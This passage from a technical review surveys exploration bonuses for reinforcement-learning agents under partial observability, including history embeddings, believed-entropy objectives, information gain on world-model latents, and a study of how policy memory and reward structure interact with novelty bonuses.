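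Guo separately ran each recurrence on 2,000 random inputs. The GRU's vectors clustered in a small region, while those from the reflections spread almost evenly over a sphere. This matched the prediction that the GRU forgets, but the GRU did best on the task that depends on the whole sequence. Guo acknowledges that the geometry didn't predict performance and leaves the reason open.

Freezing the network stops the drift but doesn't produce a good summary of the history. A random recurrence separates histories even when the difference between them doesn't matter. Reflections and rotations also carry every past input forward at full strength, including a frame of static from the first step. Guo argues that exploration needs only rough statistics of where the agent has been and doesn't require recovering the state. None of the four tasks tests this argument with observations like a screen of static.

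### History in the features, not in the bonus

In *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-Term Novelty-Based Exploration*, Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2024) use the history to train the features but not to compute the bonus. They start from inverse-dynamics features and object that inferring one action from two consecutive views is too easy. A network can do it by noticing how one object shifted, so its features need not reflect where the agent is or which landmarks are nearby. Giving the network the whole sequence would make the task even easier.

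Saade and colleagues solve this by hiding part of the sequence, a method they call Coupled Action-State Masking (CASM). At each step, a transformer receives either the embedding of the view or the action, but never both. It fills in the missing embeddings from the earlier steps, and a classifier infers the action from the result. The transformer can fill the gaps well only if the remaining views carry information about the wider surroundings, so training pushes that information into the embedding of each view.

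The bonus then uses only the embedding of the current observation. Saade and colleagues chose this to keep information about the agent's trajectory out of the novelty measure. It prevents the bonus from treating an observation as novel just because the agent reached it by a different route, but it does not reduce aliasing.

RECODE computes its bonus from a limited number of stored cluster centres, each with a count. The higher the counts of the centres near a new embedding, the smaller its bonus. If the embedding is close enough to its nearest centre, it joins that cluster and raises the count by one. Otherwise it becomes a new centre with a small probability, so a single outlier rarely takes up space. To make room, the algorithm deletes an old centre, chosen with probability proportional to 1 ÷ count². A centre with a count of 1 is therefore a hundred times as likely to be deleted as one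 with a count of 10. The deleted centre's count passes to its nearest neighbour.

RECODE's memory is lifelong, but Saade and colleagues decay old counts a little at every step to deal with drifting features. If the network changes so much that embeddings no longer land near an old centre, that centre's count shrinks until the algorithm deletes the centre. They note that drift hardly affects Never Give Up's episodic memory, because that memory is emptied before the features change much. Many of RECODE's centres still survived far longer than an episode, and the oldest dated back thousands of episodes.

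Saade and colleagues tested the combination on DM-HARD-8, a set of eight tasks in generated 3-D worlds where the agent must manipulate objects to reach an apple. Averaged over three runs, it exceeded human performance on six of the eight. Replacing one-step features with CASM features improved both RECODE and Never Give Up, and RECODE did better than Never Give Up with either kind of feature. Longer sequences therefore helped under partial observability even though the bonus never took them as input. They didn't test a bonus computed on the sequences themselves.

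### Why most of these bonuses are lifelong

All of these bonuses except DEIR's measure novelty against the whole of training. That looks like a disadvantage in procedurally generated worlds, where Henaff and colleagues found that a lifelong bonus on positions soon becomes useless. Using histories helps somewhat, because two maps produce different sequences of views, so exploring one map need not use up the bonus in the next. The bonus hardly fades if the summary of the history keeps every detail of a map, but it fades as fast as one based on position counts if the summary keeps too little.

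A purely lifelong comparison has another weakness, even when the agent can see the state. *CIG* (2026) considers an agent that explores to learn how its environment works. If the reward scores each step independently against past data, two steps in the same run both earn full credit even if they would teach the agent the same thing. To avoid this double counting, the reward has to take the current run into account.

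An agent can earn an episodic bonus on history embeddings by spinning in place, because the bonus rewards it whenever its current embedding is far from all earlier ones in the episode. Suppose a MiniGrid agent has turned through all four directions in a room and now makes four more left turns. It is back in the same hidden state and has learned nothing, but its history is four steps longer. A frozen rotation would have turned its embedding four more times and added four more inputs, so the embedding would match an earlier one only by coincidence, and the agent could keep earning the bonus. DEIR avoids this by requiring the view to be new, but it therefore gives no bonus for a room that looks identical to one already seen.

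Training the recurrence to predict the next view doesn't guarantee a solution, because a network can predict correctly from the histories before and after the extra turns while giving them different vectors. An episodic bonus needs a summary that returns to its old value when the agent returns to its old situation. The belief does this when the sensor is noiseless and the actions are reliable. In that case, a full turn can change the probabilities the first time but not the second.

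## Novelty measured on the belief

Some researchers compute rewards from the agent's belief, so that the agent explores the hidden state as far as it can estimate it. Zamboni and colleagues want the agent to visit as many states as possible, and use the belief to guess which ones it has visited. Others want the agent to learn, and reward observations that change the belief or make it more certain. These aims can conflict, because an agent that stays uncertain about its position can seem to have visited every state without learning where it is. An agent that always knows its position can visit new states, but it learns nothing about its position by moving.

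### Maximum believed entropy

The goal that Zamboni and colleagues set in their 2024 work on belief is the state entropy of a single episode. Since the agent can't see its state, it draws one at random from its belief after each step. If it gives the left room 0.8 and the right room 0.2, it draws the left room four times out of five. The draws form a believed path s̃₁, …, s̃_T, and the agent maximises

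J = E[ H(d(s̃₁, …, s̃_T)) ]

where d is the share of steps the path spends in each state, H is the entropy, and E averages over episodes and draws. They call this objective maximum believed entropy.

In the four-room grid, an agent that can work out its exact cell from its moves always draws its true cell from its belief. This objective is therefore higher for covering all 36 cells than for circling the four central ones, while observation entropy is the same for both.

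Like an episodic bonus, the objective depends on one episode at a time, but it gives the whole episode one score instead of scoring each step. The learning algorithm runs a batch of 10 episodes, scores each one, and makes the actions from the high-scoring episodes more likely.

The policy also takes the belief as input. It is a table with one row of action probabilities for each state, and the agent averages the rows using its belief as weights. Suppose the row for the left room gives "forward" a probability of 0.9 and the row for the right room gives it 0.1. An agent with a belief of 0.8 for the left room then moves forward with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For a 36-cell grid with four actions, the table has 144 entries. Zamboni and colleagues also tried giving every reachable belief its own row. These tables needed about 10,000 rows in one small world and 100,000 in another,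 and the policies performed worse.

### Gaining by staying uncertain

The agent's actions affect its belief, so it can raise its score by keeping the belief vague. Zamboni and colleagues call this hallucination.

Suppose a world has two cells, the sensor reveals nothing, and the agent never moves. Its belief stays at 0.5 for each cell for 10 steps, so the believed path is like 10 flips of a fair coin. An even split of the flips has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 6–4 split has 0.97 bits. The average over all possible outcomes is 0.92 bits, while the entropy of the agent's true states is 0 because it stays in one cell.

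How misleading the score can be depends on the hallucination probability p, the chance that a believed path has higher entropy than the true path behind it. For a true path with entropy H in a world of S states, Zamboni and colleagues prove that

H ≥ (J − p log₂ S) ÷ (1 − p)

In a 36-cell world with a believed entropy of 4 bits, the lower bound on the true entropy is 3.98 bits if p is 0.02 and 2.83 bits if p is 0.5. Once p exceeds about 0.77, the bound guarantees nothing.

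To discourage hallucination, they subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each episode's score:

score = H(d(s̃₁, …, s̃_T)) − ρ Σₜ H(bₜ)

where bₜ is the belief at step t and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. About 0.02 worked best. In the two-cell world, the motionless agent has 1 bit of belief entropy at each of 10 steps, so it pays 0.2 bits and its score falls from 0.92 to 0.72. An agent that knows its position and spends five steps in each cell still scores 1. But an agent that knows its position and visits the other cell only once scores 0.47, less than the agent that never moved.

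The penalty grows with episode length and the number of states, so it is stronger in larger worlds. In a 36-cell grid with 36-step episodes, an agent that always considers every cell equally likely has a believed entropy of about 4.4 bits, of which the penalty removes 3.7. If ρ were too large, the agent would avoid any region where its sensor works badly.

### Tests in small grids

In 2024, Zamboni and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds with no extrinsic reward. One is a single 5 × 5 room in which the agent receives a noisy reading of its position. The other three are 6 × 6 grids of four identical rooms, where the agent receives a noisy position, the number of its room, or only whether it is in the left or right half of the grid. Each episode has as many steps as the grid has cells, so an agent can cover the whole grid only if it never repeats a cell. In some versions, each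 action has a 10% chance of being replaced by one of the other three.

Zamboni and colleagues trained agents to maximise observation entropy, believed entropy, believed entropy with the penalty, or true state entropy, which requires a simulator. All the agents used belief-averaged policies, so they differed only in what they were trained to maximise. They evaluated every agent by its true state entropy and averaged each result over 16 runs.

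With reliable actions and little sensor noise, all four objectives worked equally well, in line with the companion paper by Zamboni and colleagues. As the observations got worse, agents that maximised observation entropy covered much less of the grid, while those that maximised believed entropy lost little. Unreliable actions hurt both. Agents trained with the penalty always either learned faster or ended with better coverage than agents trained without it. Their true coverage rose as their belief entropy fell, whereas the beliefs of agents trained without the penalty became very uncertain.

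Training on true state entropy gave the best results in most cases. The penalised objective did slightly better in one world where the observations revealed very little. All the agents had the same kind of policy and were scored on true state entropy, so this advantage must come from how well the training runs went rather than from a better objective.

These experiments used exact beliefs. To simulate an imperfect estimate, Zamboni and colleagues added random noise with a variance of up to 0.04 to every entry of the belief. With small errors, the agents covered almost as much as with exact beliefs, and agents with the penalty handled larger errors much better. The largest noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, which is big compared with the 0.028 that a uniform belief gives each of 36 cells. However, independent noise differs from the errors of a learned model, which can make the same mistake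 every time the agent enters a certain room.

Savas, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) had earlier studied a related entropy in *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, where the goal was for an agent to finish its task while making its route as hard as possible for an observer to predict. They proved that an agent with partial observations can never achieve a higher route entropy than one that sees the state. Route entropy doesn't measure coverage, since an agent that repeats the same tour of every cell covers everything but is perfectly predictable.

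### Rewards for learning about the state

An agent can also receive a reward for what an observation teaches it. The usual measure is information gain, the KL divergence from the belief before the observation to the belief after it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

b = KL( q(z | o, h) ‖ p(z | h) )

where z is the estimated state, o the new observation and h the history. Consider the robot whose sensor identifies one of two rooms correctly 80% of the time. Its first "left" reading moves its belief in the left room from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.28 bits. A second "left" reading moves it to 0.94, a gain of 0.12 bits.

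Some methods reward the drop in the belief's entropy instead. In the example, the reward for the second reading would be 0.40 bits. A "right" reading at that point would return the belief to 0.5 and give a reward of −0.28 bits, although its information gain is 0.32 bits. The two measures have the same average over possible readings, but only the entropy drop can be negative. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) uses the entropy drop as a reward in a game played over several matches. The reward covers the agent's beliefs about hidden parameters and about relics on the map. Its weight falls linearly from match to match so that the agent explores early and later uses what it has learned.

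Information gain measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty, which visit counts don't. In the example where a sign's colour marks the correct door, reading the sign gives 1 bit in every episode because the agent starts each one not knowing the colour. Reading it again in the same episode gives nothing.

The measure also separates some kinds of noise from useful information, because the uncertainty about the next observation has two parts:

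H(O | h) = E[ H(O | z, h) ] + I(O; Z | h)

Observation noise and expected information gain together make up expected surprise. A reward for surprise therefore includes the noise, unlike a reward for information gain alone.

But randomness can also be part of the state. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a fair die. The face that comes up is part of the state, so each throw yields an information gain of log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. An agent could keep throwing the die forever and collect the full reward every time.

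### Beliefs from a world model

In large environments, an agent needs a learned substitute for the belief. A common choice is a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how the environment will respond to actions. A recurrent world model updates a vector called the latent state with each observation. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats this updating as belief estimation.

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, computed rewards on the latent states of DreamerV3, a world-model agent with discrete latent states. They compared two measures of curiosity:

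novelty = −log( N(z) ÷ Σ N )

information gain = KL( p(z′ | z, a, o′) ‖ p(z′ | z, a) )

N(z) is the number of times the agent has been in latent state z, and the sum is over all latent states. In the second formula, the model predicts the next latent state z′ from the current one and the action a, then estimates it again after receiving the observation o′. The reward is the difference between the two estimates.

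The agents saw only part of a MiniGrid world, as an image. The world contained walls, lava that ended the episode, and ice on which the agent slipped at random. Agents rewarded for information gain explored more thoroughly than agents rewarded for novelty. The same was true of simpler agents that received their exact position and direction, though they were drawn to the ice and often slipped into the lava as a result.

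Novelty did badly with DreamerV3 because the latent states changed slightly all the time. Suppose two of a latent state's components each flicker among ten values while the agent stands still. The agent then passes through 100 different latent states, and each counts as new the first time. The learned representation itself causes this spurious novelty. In Mantiuk and colleagues' experiments, agents rewarded for novelty had the least varied observations and actions.

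Information gain failed in a harmless world whose walls moved at random. The agent kept watching the walls and rarely reached the goal, even though its observations were very varied. The formula predicts this failure because the model must record where the walls are to reproduce the image. Their positions therefore become part of the latent state, and each move provides information, as each throw of the die does. Mantiuk and colleagues instead describe the result as a practical failure to tell uncertainty that experience can reduce from uncertainty that it can't.

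Adding a reward for empowerment, which measures the agent's control over what happens next, generally matched or improved on either reward alone in tests on new layouts. Empowerment alone worked well in the random worlds but kept agents in safe, open areas of the predictable ones.

### Learning how the world works

Another solution is to reward information about the fixed rules of the environment instead of its current state. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) studies an agent that keeps a probability distribution over the unknown parameters θ of its transition function. The agent's reward is the drop in its uncertainty about θ after each transition. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis prove that this reward goes to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the environment's dynamics and rewards. If θ is the set of probabilities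 of a die's six faces, the hundredth throw gives a reward of less than 0.04 bits, while rewarding information about the current face would give 2.58 bits.

Their analysis assumes that the agent sees the state. *CIG* applies a similar idea to the latent states of DreamerV2, an earlier version of the same kind of world model, and treats the latent state as if it were the true one. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state, and takes their disagreement as a sign that the agent hasn't yet learned what happens there. At each step of an imagined run of 15 steps, the reward is

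b = log(D + n − R)

where D is the disagreement at this step, n is the estimated noise, and R is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the run already account for. With D = 4 and n = 1, the first step earns log 5, or 1.61. If the next step has exactly the same pattern of disagreement, R is 3.2 and the reward falls to 0.59. If its pattern is unrelated, the reward stays at 1.61.

In MiniGrid, the CIG agent completed about ten times as many episodes of a seven-room task as an agent that used the disagreement alone. On a version of Obstructed Maze, a method based on state entropy succeeded about twice as often as CIG. With random distractors added to the observations, the methods that didn't use disagreement almost never succeeded, while both methods that used it still did.

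Rewards for learning the rules have the opposite weakness from information gain on the state. Once the agent knows that red signs mark the left door and green signs the right, it learns nothing more about the rules from reading the sign, so the reward for reading it disappears. The agent still has to read the sign in every episode, but only the extrinsic reward can keep it doing so.

### Which rewards select informative behaviour

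In their October 2026 paper, Viteri and colleagues ask whether the best policies for each reward collect the best evidence available.

In their terms, a world is one possible way for the environment to respond, and the agent doesn't know which world it is in. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone who also doesn't know the world could use A's record of actions and observations to generate records with the same probabilities as B's in every possible world. The match may be approximate, as long as it becomes as close as desired when A runs for longer. A strictly dominates B if, in addition, B's records can't be used to match A's in this way. The error is the largest mismatch in any world when the person uses the method that makes this mismatch smallest.

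In the alarm example, inspection strictly dominates play. A record from play mode doesn't reveal the answer that inspection gives, and guessing that answer leaves an error of 1/2.

Their case against state entropy needs only three states. The agent starts in one state and chooses between a test and a random move. The test takes it to state 0 or state 1 depending on an unknown bit, and the random move takes it to either with equal probability. It then stays there forever. Let p be the probability that it chooses the test. With discount factor γ, the entropy of the states it visits, averaged over many runs, is

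h(γ) + γ h((1 + p) ÷ 2)

where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. This is highest at p = 0. With γ = 0.9, always moving at random gives 1.37 bits and always testing gives 0.47. The agent that maximises entropy therefore settles in a random state that reveals nothing about the bit.

This result doesn't transfer directly to maximum believed entropy, which measures entropy within a single episode. In any one episode, the agent visits the starting state and one other state whichever action it takes, so the random move and the test get the same score.

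The table shows the errors of the best policies for each reward. The examples differ, so the sizes of the errors can't be used to rank the rewards.

| Reward | Example | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, 64 steps or more | Alarm | 1/2 |
| Surprise at the next observation | Alarm | 1/2 |
| Empowerment | Alarm | 1/2 |
| State entropy across runs | Three states | 1/2 |
| Entropy of actions and transitions | Five states | 1/3 |
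| Absolute change in belief, γ ≥ 0.9 | Four hidden bits | 1/2 |
| Information gain or squared change in belief, γ < 1 | Alarm and four hidden bits | 0 |

In the example with four hidden bits, two rewards based on beliefs favor different actions. One action reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. With no discounting, information gain is 4 bits for the first action and 3 for the second. The absolute change in belief, which adds up how far each probability moved, is 1.875 for the first and 3 for the second. With this reward, several small changes in belief can earn more than one large change that leaves the agent better informed. Information gain doesn't have this problem because the expected gains over any sequence of observations add up to the total reduction in uncertainty.

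Viteri and colleagues prove that this works generally when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero initial probability. Without discounting, a policy that strictly dominates another always has a higher total information gain and a higher total squared change in belief. With infinitely many worlds, the guarantee can fail. For example, if the alarm could ring after any delay, every policy earns exactly 2 bits in total without discounting, because an agent that watches forever resolves nearly all its uncertainty anyway.

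They also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration, but no algorithm can compute it for all policies. In a test on 22 small sets of worlds, a simplified version had lower errors than the squared change in belief on 18, equal errors on two and higher errors on two. It had no wins in an earlier benchmark, so its advantage isn't established.

The reward in the five-state example comes from the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards varied actions and outcomes for their own sake. The best policy in that example reads the hidden bit only a third of the time. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, applied the principle to exact beliefs in a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source is full or empty, and the agent can tell which only by standing there. The agent uses energy at every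 step and can't move once it has none left. It was rewarded only for the variety of its actions, and it explored the grid widely and often switched between the sources.

An agent based on active inference, a theory in which agents seek both preferred and informative outcomes, mostly stayed near one source. This may be partly because the theory penalises noise in the expected observations. Each source's signal is a coin flip unless the agent is at that source, so the penalty is 2 bits per step away from both sources and 1 bit at either of them. The agent can keep this penalty low by staying at one source, even when it has nothing left to learn there.

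Both the theory and this experiment use exact solutions and a known set of possibilities. They show what a reward encourages, but an agent that has to learn from experience might still do better with a reward that fails Viteri and colleagues' test.

### The cost of a belief, and beliefs that are wrong

The main objection to these methods is that computing exact beliefs requires a model of the environment and a list of its states, which is much of what exploration is supposed to discover. The list can also be very long. The 16 × 16 Door Key task has 196 cells inside its outer wall, so there are about 150,000 combinations of the agent's position and direction and the key's position, without counting the possible positions of the dividing wall and the door. Zamboni and colleagues avoid this by assuming a procedure that supplies approximate beliefs, and they leave building such a procedure into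 the method to later work.

A world model doesn't need a list of states, but its latent state may not be a correct belief. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes the latent state as an approximation limited by the model's capacity and its data. Those data come from the agent's own exploration, so, as with history embeddings, exploration and the learned representation depend on each other. If the model hasn't yet learned to keep the sign's colour, an agent rewarded for changes in its belief gets no bonus for checking the sign again.

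Errors in the belief can also increase the reward. Suppose that in the two-cell world the agent stands still while its learned belief switches at every step from certainty about one cell to certainty about the other. The agent's believed entropy is 1 bit, the maximum, and the penalty on uncertainty is zero. The penalty lowers the reward for vague beliefs but not for confident mistakes, so an agent that maximises the reward will tend to find actions that produce such mistakes.

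To make learned beliefs more reliable, *The Wasserstein Believer* (2023) and *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (2025) train networks to estimate the belief itself. According to *World Models*, recurrent world models can maintain coherent beliefs over thousands of steps in *NetHack*, far longer than policies that receive only a few recent frames.

*Distill-Belief* (2026) trains an agent to locate and characterise the source of a physical field. The reward uses the information gain computed by a particle filter, which represents the belief as a large set of weighted guesses, and the learning algorithm clips unusually large values. The policy uses a learned summary of the same belief, which takes less compute. Errors in that summary can't inflate the reward because the reward doesn't depend on it, but the particle filter still requires the likelihood of each reading for each possible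 source.

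## The view that memory and reward structure are the constraint

A bonus can lead an agent to useful information, but that information helps only if the agent's policy remembers it and acts on it. On this view, improving the bonus's input matters less than the policy's memory and what the task's reward trains the policy to remember. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by varying the memory and the reward while always computing the bonus from the current observation.

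### One bonus, six kinds of memory

They trained six kinds of agent, one without memory and five that carry a state of fixed size from step to step. Two of the five use GRU and LSTM, standard recurrent networks in which learned gates control what each step adds to the state and removes from it. The other three use RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2, which are newer networks for modelling long sequences.

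Each agent trained separately with no bonus, with E3B and with NovelD. A separate network computed the bonus from the observations, with no access to the policy's memory. The learning algorithm multiplied the bonus by 0.03 and added the result to the extrinsic reward, so the bonus could affect the memory only through training. All six kinds of memory used the same settings. The score is the share of test episodes solved, averaged over the last fifth of training and over 10 runs.

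The three tasks differ in how the agent gets the information it must remember:

- In MysteryPath, an invisible path leads from the start to a visible goal, and each episode has a new path. The agent sees its own position. A step off the path returns it to the start but leaves the path unchanged, so it has to find the safe tiles by trial and error and remember them. It has 128 steps.
- In MemoryS13, the MiniGrid memory task with the 3 × 3 view, the agent must look at the object near the start and then choose the matching one at a junction beyond a corridor. Guessing succeeds half the time.
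- In TinyReproduce, the agent sees ten symbols, one at a time, and must repeat them in reverse order. There are four possible symbols. Its actions don't affect what it sees, and one mistake ends the episode.

The table gives the scores without a bonus and with E3B when the reward comes only at the end.

| Memory | MysteryPath, none | MysteryPath, E3B | MemoryS13, none | MemoryS13, E3B | TinyReproduce, none | TinyReproduce, E3B |
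|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In MysteryPath, the five agents with memory did about equally badly without a bonus, but their scores diverged with E3B. GRU gained little, and not because the bonus was too weak. In a preliminary sweep, raising the bonus weight from 0.003 to 0.03 lifted RetNet from 0.30 to 0.48, while GRU stayed between 0.12 and 0.18. At a weight of 0.1, the two most responsive agents scored zero, though each had only one run. The agent without memory got worse with E3B. Malegaonkar and colleagues suggest that the bonus drew it towards new tiles, which it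 couldn't remember, and that it therefore lost the occasional success it had from wandering.

In MemoryS13, the agent has to remember only which of two objects it saw. None of the ten GRU runs learned the task without a bonus, and all ten did with E3B. For agents that could already learn the task, the bonus mainly sped up learning. GatedDeltaNet needed 12.6 million steps to reach a steady 75% success rate without a bonus, 1.5 million with E3B and 0.7 million with NovelD. Mamba-2's drop under E3B is within the variation between runs. Whether the bonus equalises the architectures, as Malegaonkar and colleagues describe it, depends on the scale used to compare them. On a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 1, the spread between architectures is about the same with E3B as without it.

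In TinyReproduce, neither bonus changed any score by more than 0.08. RetNet, one of the best agents in MysteryPath, never reproduced the sequence, while GRU did so 90% of the time. The best type of memory therefore depends on the task, so memory capacity is not a single quantity that a bonus multiplies.

### Changing what the reward pays for

Malegaonkar and colleagues then changed the reward in MysteryPath and kept everything else the same. The table shows the scores for GRU and GatedDeltaNet.

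| Reward | GRU: none | GRU: E3B | GRU: NovelD | GatedDeltaNet: none | GatedDeltaNet: E3B | GatedDeltaNet: NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Goal, with a small charge for each fall | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Goal, plus 0.1 for each step of progress | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Goal, plus a tiny reward for revisiting tiles | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

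The penalty is 1/128 for each step off the path. An agent that has learned the path never incurs it, so the penalty doesn't change the best policy or its return. But without a bonus, all six kinds of agent scored zero. They learned to stay on tiles they had found to be safe until time ran out. They never reached the goal in 20 million steps, so their training data never contained the reward for reaching it. With either bonus, GRU and GatedDeltaNet first reached the goal within 10,000 steps in the runs that Malegaonkar and colleagues timed.

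The average bonus per step was 2.6 times the penalty for a fall with E3B and only 0.3 times with NovelD. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonuses don't work by outweighing the penalty. However, they compare an average over all steps with a penalty that applies only to falls. NovelD gives a bonus only on first visits, so its bonus for trying a new tile is larger than its average and may well exceed the penalty.

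A similar penalty for movement in MemoryS13 didn't stop the agents from reaching the junction. Malegaonkar and colleagues say this is because the task has no place to wait without a penalty, but their appendix describes an action that leaves the agent where it is and carries no penalty.

The reward for progress directly trains the agent to remember the path. With this reward and no novelty bonus, RetNet scored 0.75, higher than any agent scored with a bonus and only the goal reward. Adding E3B lowered the scores of four of the five agents with memory by 0.08 to 0.14 and left GatedDeltaNet's about the same. NovelD, which gives its bonus less often, interfered less and raised GatedDeltaNet's score to 0.82.

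The reward for revisiting tiles tests whether any frequent reward would have the same effect, since it gives no information about the path. With this reward and no bonus, every agent with memory scored 0.07 or less. Adding E3B brought them back to about their scores with the goal reward alone. This supports the claim that a frequent reward replaces a bonus only if it trains the memory the task needs. But although the revisit reward is as frequent as the progress reward, it is less than a hundredth of the size, at about 0.0008 per revisit. E3B gave about 0.02 per step with the goal reward alone, so it could have outweighed the revisit reward.

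Across all the MysteryPath runs with memory and either no bonus or E3B, the choice of memory explained 27% of the variation in success. The bonus and the reward explained 19% each, and their interaction explained another 16%.

### Reward machines and two kinds of sparsity

All three tasks normally give a reward only at the end, so reward frequency can't explain why the same bonus had different effects. Malegaonkar and colleagues therefore classify tasks by how much memory a simple automaton needs to assign the reward.

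A reward machine is an automaton with a finite number of states. At each step it reads the current observation, the action and the next observation, pays a reward and may change state. A machine encodes a task if every policy has the same expected return under the machine as in the task. It is perfect if its state x and the current observation o predict the next observation o′ and the reward r as well as the full history does, for every action a:

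Pr(o′, r | history, a) = Pr(o′, r | o, x, a)

A reward is structurally sparse if some machine encodes the task without being perfect, or if no machine encodes it at all. In the first case, the agent can't learn from the reward alone everything it needs to remember, because a machine can output the correct reward without storing all of that information. A reward is structurally dense if every machine that encodes the task is perfect.

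Potential sparsity concerns single actions. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward from the machine and breaks ties at random. Each reward can be changed by adding γφ(next) − φ(now), where φ assigns a value to each combination of machine state and observation. If some φ makes the greedy policy collect more reward in the real task, the original reward is potentially sparse, because the immediate reward is too low for an action whose benefit comes later. Malegaonkar and colleagues prove that if a reward is dense in both senses, the greedy policy is already optimal.

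The reward machine for MysteryPath needs only one state and gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal. It keeps no record of the path, so it isn't perfect. Suppose a fork has one safe side. An agent that fell on the left should now go right, and one that fell on the right should go left, but both have the same observation and machine state. The reward is structurally sparse, so how much the bonus helps depends on what the agent's memory can keep without being trained directly.

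The MemoryS13 machine has three states, one for each possible object and one for an agent that hasn't looked. At the junction, it gives a reward of 1 for choosing the matching object and 0 for the other, or 0.5 for either choice if the agent hasn't looked. Any machine that encodes a simplified version of the task has to keep track of the object, so the reward trains the agent to remember it. But looking gives no immediate reward. In the simplified task, looking is one of four actions at the start, so a greedy policy looks a quarter of the time. With γ = 0.999, its expected return is 0.375γ + 0.25γ² ≈ 0.62, compared with about 1.00 for a policy that always looks. If φ is the best return from each point, looking gets a corrected reward of 0 and walking past gets −0.50. The reward is therefore potentially sparse, and a bonus can supply the missing incentive to look.

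The TinyReproduce machine has to store the whole sequence, one of about a million possibilities, to assign rewards correctly, because the observation is the same after a wrong answer as after a right one. In a version that gives a reward of 0.1 for each correct symbol, the greedy policy is already optimal, so a bonus can't improve on it.

The classification is less clear-cut than these examples suggest. MemoryS13 is structurally dense only in the simplified version. In the full task, the corridor cells look alike, so the machine can't predict the next observation and the reward counts as structurally sparse, as in MysteryPath. TinyReproduce with the reward at the end is potentially sparse, which alone suggests that a bonus should help. Malegaonkar and colleagues need a separate argument to explain why it doesn't. They argue that the agent can change what it sees only by making a mistake that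 ends the episode, so a bonus on observations never favours a worse policy.

Some tasks have no perfect finite machine. Suppose an agent takes noisy peeks at a hidden coin and then guesses which side is up. Each matching peek raises the agent's confidence, as repeated readings do for the robot in the two-room example. The expected reward of a guess is different at each level of confidence, so each level needs its own machine state, and the number of levels is unlimited. But if the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, a machine with one state for each belief is perfect.

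### Remembering and using

Malegaonkar and colleagues tested whether the bonus succeeds because varied experience trains a better memory. They trained simple classifiers to read the hidden information from the recurrent state, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In MysteryPath, E3B raised GatedDeltaNet's success from 0.17 to 0.62 but raised the classifier's score by only 0.016. The classifier's score fell for GRU and LSTM. In MemoryS13, GRU and LSTM agents trained without a bonus failed the task, although the classifier could usually tell from their state which object they had seen, scoring 0.93 for GRU and 0.88 for LSTM.

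These tests used only two runs per combination. An untrained network also scored 0.94 or more in MemoryS13, because its random connections happen to preserve the object's identity. This fits Guo's finding that frozen recurrences can be useful, but it means the MemoryS13 test couldn't detect an improvement. If the results hold, the bonus mainly changes where the agent goes, and the rest of the improvement comes from training the policy to use what it remembers.

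Malegaonkar and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used only one learning algorithm, tasks with discrete actions, and episodic bonuses computed from observations. Their theorem covers only cases where a bonus can't help, and their explanation of the MysteryPath and MemoryS13 results rests on experiments. They left out transformers, which keep a growing record of the episode and would have required a different training method.

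The study also doesn't show whether a better input to the bonus would help, because it didn't vary that input. Its tasks suit a bonus on the current observation, because MysteryPath shows the agent its position and the object in MemoryS13 looks different from the plain corridor. A reward for information about the path might have led GRU to test tiles more efficiently, but it would still have had to remember the results.

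### When a policy without memory does better

In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) tested eight bonuses with a plain policy network and with an LSTM. They used the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* without extrinsic reward and the largest Door Key task in MiniGrid, with ten runs of 10 million steps for each combination. Some bonuses did significantly worse with the LSTM. On *Super Mario Bros.*, the best set-up included the LSTM only for E3B and for the episodic part of Never Give Up's bonus. On Door Key, the best set-up for every bonus had no LSTM.

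Yuan and colleagues suggest that an LSTM gives the policy information about the current episode, while most of the bonuses reward novelty over all of training. That fits the *Super Mario Bros.* results but not E3B's results on Door Key, since E3B is an episodic bonus. Another possible reason is that the learning algorithm's settings, which they kept fixed, suited the plain network better.

The learning set-up also strongly affected results. An earlier paper reported that agents with ICM and RND scored zero on the largest Door Key task, while Yuan and colleagues' versions scored 0.60 and an agent without a bonus scored 0.37. Most of the bonuses failed unless the researchers rescaled them during training. A comparison of bonuses can therefore partly reflect how carefully each one was set up.

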